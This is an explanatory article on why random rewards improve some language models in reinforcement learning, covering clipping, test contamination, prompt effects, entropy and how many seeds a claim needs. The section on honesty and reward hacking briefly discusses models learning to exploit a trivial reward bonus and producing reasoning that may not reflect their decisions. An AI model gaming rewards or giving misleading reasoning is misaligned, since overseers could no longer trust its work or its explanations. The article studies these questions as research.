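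### Does clipping explain the gains?

To test this, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards without clipping. They either removed clipping from the loss or kept it from taking effect by changing the batch sizes so that each set of answers was used for only one update, which keeps ρ at 1. With clipping, accuracy rose consistently across seeds. Without it, accuracy did not rise on average, and in the main comparison neither did the use of code. But the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and removing clipping from the loss made results so erratic that some runs reached high accuracy by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but they give clipping as their explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

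Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Using the same model and similar settings, they found that runs without clipping often improved and that runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

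The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence against Shao and colleagues' account than the calculation is, because under random rewards the unclipped part points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out. If the correction always pointed the same way, it would have moved the model as far as the unclipped part after 17², or 289, updates.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. They calculate the average damage as n(G − n)/G, where n is the number of right answers in a group of G. This is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. This damage also equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given the right answers, so on average random rewards give right answers no advantage. The formula can help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but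 not why they improve.

Clipping mattered for stability. Without it, the accuracy of a Llama model previously trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. But around step 150, the model's gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply.

Training can also collapse because the software that generates answers and the software that computes updates give the same token slightly different probabilities. In a sparse model, the two may also send the token through different parts of the network. If the generation software computes 0.020 and the update software computes 0.025, ρ is 1.25 before any update, which is above the upper clipping limit. Fixing the mismatch could therefore change which tokens clipping affects, but the experiments with random rewards weren't designed to test this.

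### Contaminated tests and better prompts

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Without being shown the rest, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none.

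Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved it, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues had similarly found that most of the gains from spurious rewards disappeared on a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than the models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memory and locates a switch from reasoning to memorized answers in particular layers of the network.

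Part of the gain may come from a poor starting prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt format and 69.0% with only the question. Training with random rewards raised the model's score from 49.4% to 70.8%, so changing the prompt could achieve most of that improvement without training. Shao and colleagues themselves got 68.8% by adding meaningless Latin placeholder text to the prompt. In a reply to several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat simple prompting before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

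Chen and colleagues object that contamination can't explain the gains, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, didn't gain as much, while the stronger Llama model did. The smaller Qwen model's result suggests that contamination alone isn't enough. But the Llama model's predecessors had also shown signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its gain doesn't show that random rewards work without contamination.

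*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from synthetic problems. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after its developers switched to a more selective data mix. In 16 pairs of runs, both checkpoints trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. How the model responded to identical training therefore depended on what it had learned before.

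In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Contamination probably explains part of the gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can also bring out abilities that don't depend on having seen the test.

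### Clipping and variety

The clearest behavioural effect of clipping is on the variety of a model's answers, which researchers measure by entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so a change in entropy doesn't by itself explain a change in accuracy.

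According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the upper clipping limit lowers entropy by holding back unlikely tokens that happen to earn a reward. The lower limit raises entropy, presumably because it stops training from pushing unlikely tokens down further. With correct rewards, training itself reduces entropy by suppressing wrong lines of reasoning, so entropy fell even with a setting that had raised it under random rewards.

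Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety. A model that is right half the time on every problem has an average accuracy of 50%, and it will almost certainly solve any given problem at least once in 32 attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has the same average, but more attempts don't help it solve any more problems. In the paper's experiments with different clipping limits, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts closely followed entropy, while average accuracy had no clear relation to it.

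*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar narrowing from this kind of training in general. The trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt, but fewer when both were given enough attempts. The clipping experiments suggest that the upper limit contributes to this narrowing.

Clipping can affect scores as well. In *It's Not You, It's Clipping* (2025), removing clipping raised the accuracy of a small maths model from 52.3% to 58.3% on one benchmark. Without clipping, a smaller general model improved on some tests but got worse on another.

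### Honesty and reward hacking

Length, use of code and variety are easy to measure automatically. Liu, Shao, Chen and their colleagues did not test whether changing a stabilizer makes a model more honest or more prone to reward hacking. The side-reward example gives a reason to expect an effect on reward hacking, since dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial bonus count as much as a right answer. But it doesn't show how often a model would learn to exploit this.

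Mendi and Bent measured whether a model's written reasoning influences its decisions, which is closer to honesty. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation, reasoned about it, and then decided whether to speak. They varied the reward but not GRPO's stabilizers, so their study doesn't show what a stabilizer does. But they ran each kind of training with three seeds, which shows how much a behavioural result can vary by chance.

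### How many runs a claim needs

Mendi and Bent changed the model's reasoning in two ways and counted how often its decision changed. Cutting off the second half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of the original model's decisions, and replacing all the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The difference of 12.6 percentage points shows that the content of the first half had some influence on the decision. A negative difference would mean that cutting off the second half changed more decisions than replacing all the reasoning with filler.

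They then trained the model with GRPO, either rewarding only correct decisions or adding a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. The table shows the same difference after training.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

With the plain reward, the effect changed sign between seeds, yet each result was statistically significant across conversations (p ≤ 0.02). Someone who had trained only with the second seed could have reported that reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning misleading, and someone who had used only the third could have reported the opposite. Testing on more conversations wouldn't have helped, because that measures one model more precisely without showing what another seed would produce. Treating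 the three runs as three observations gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.20 to +0.26 for the plain reward's average effect.

The two averages differ by 0.056, which is slightly less than the typical variation between runs. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability would take about two dozen runs for each reward. This estimate is rough because three seeds give only a vague idea of the variation.

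Averages over many runs can also mislead. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo checkpoint on the earlier one's answers, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. Almost all of that came from one run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. A study with three seeds would probably have missed the outlier and found no effect, or included it and found a very large one.
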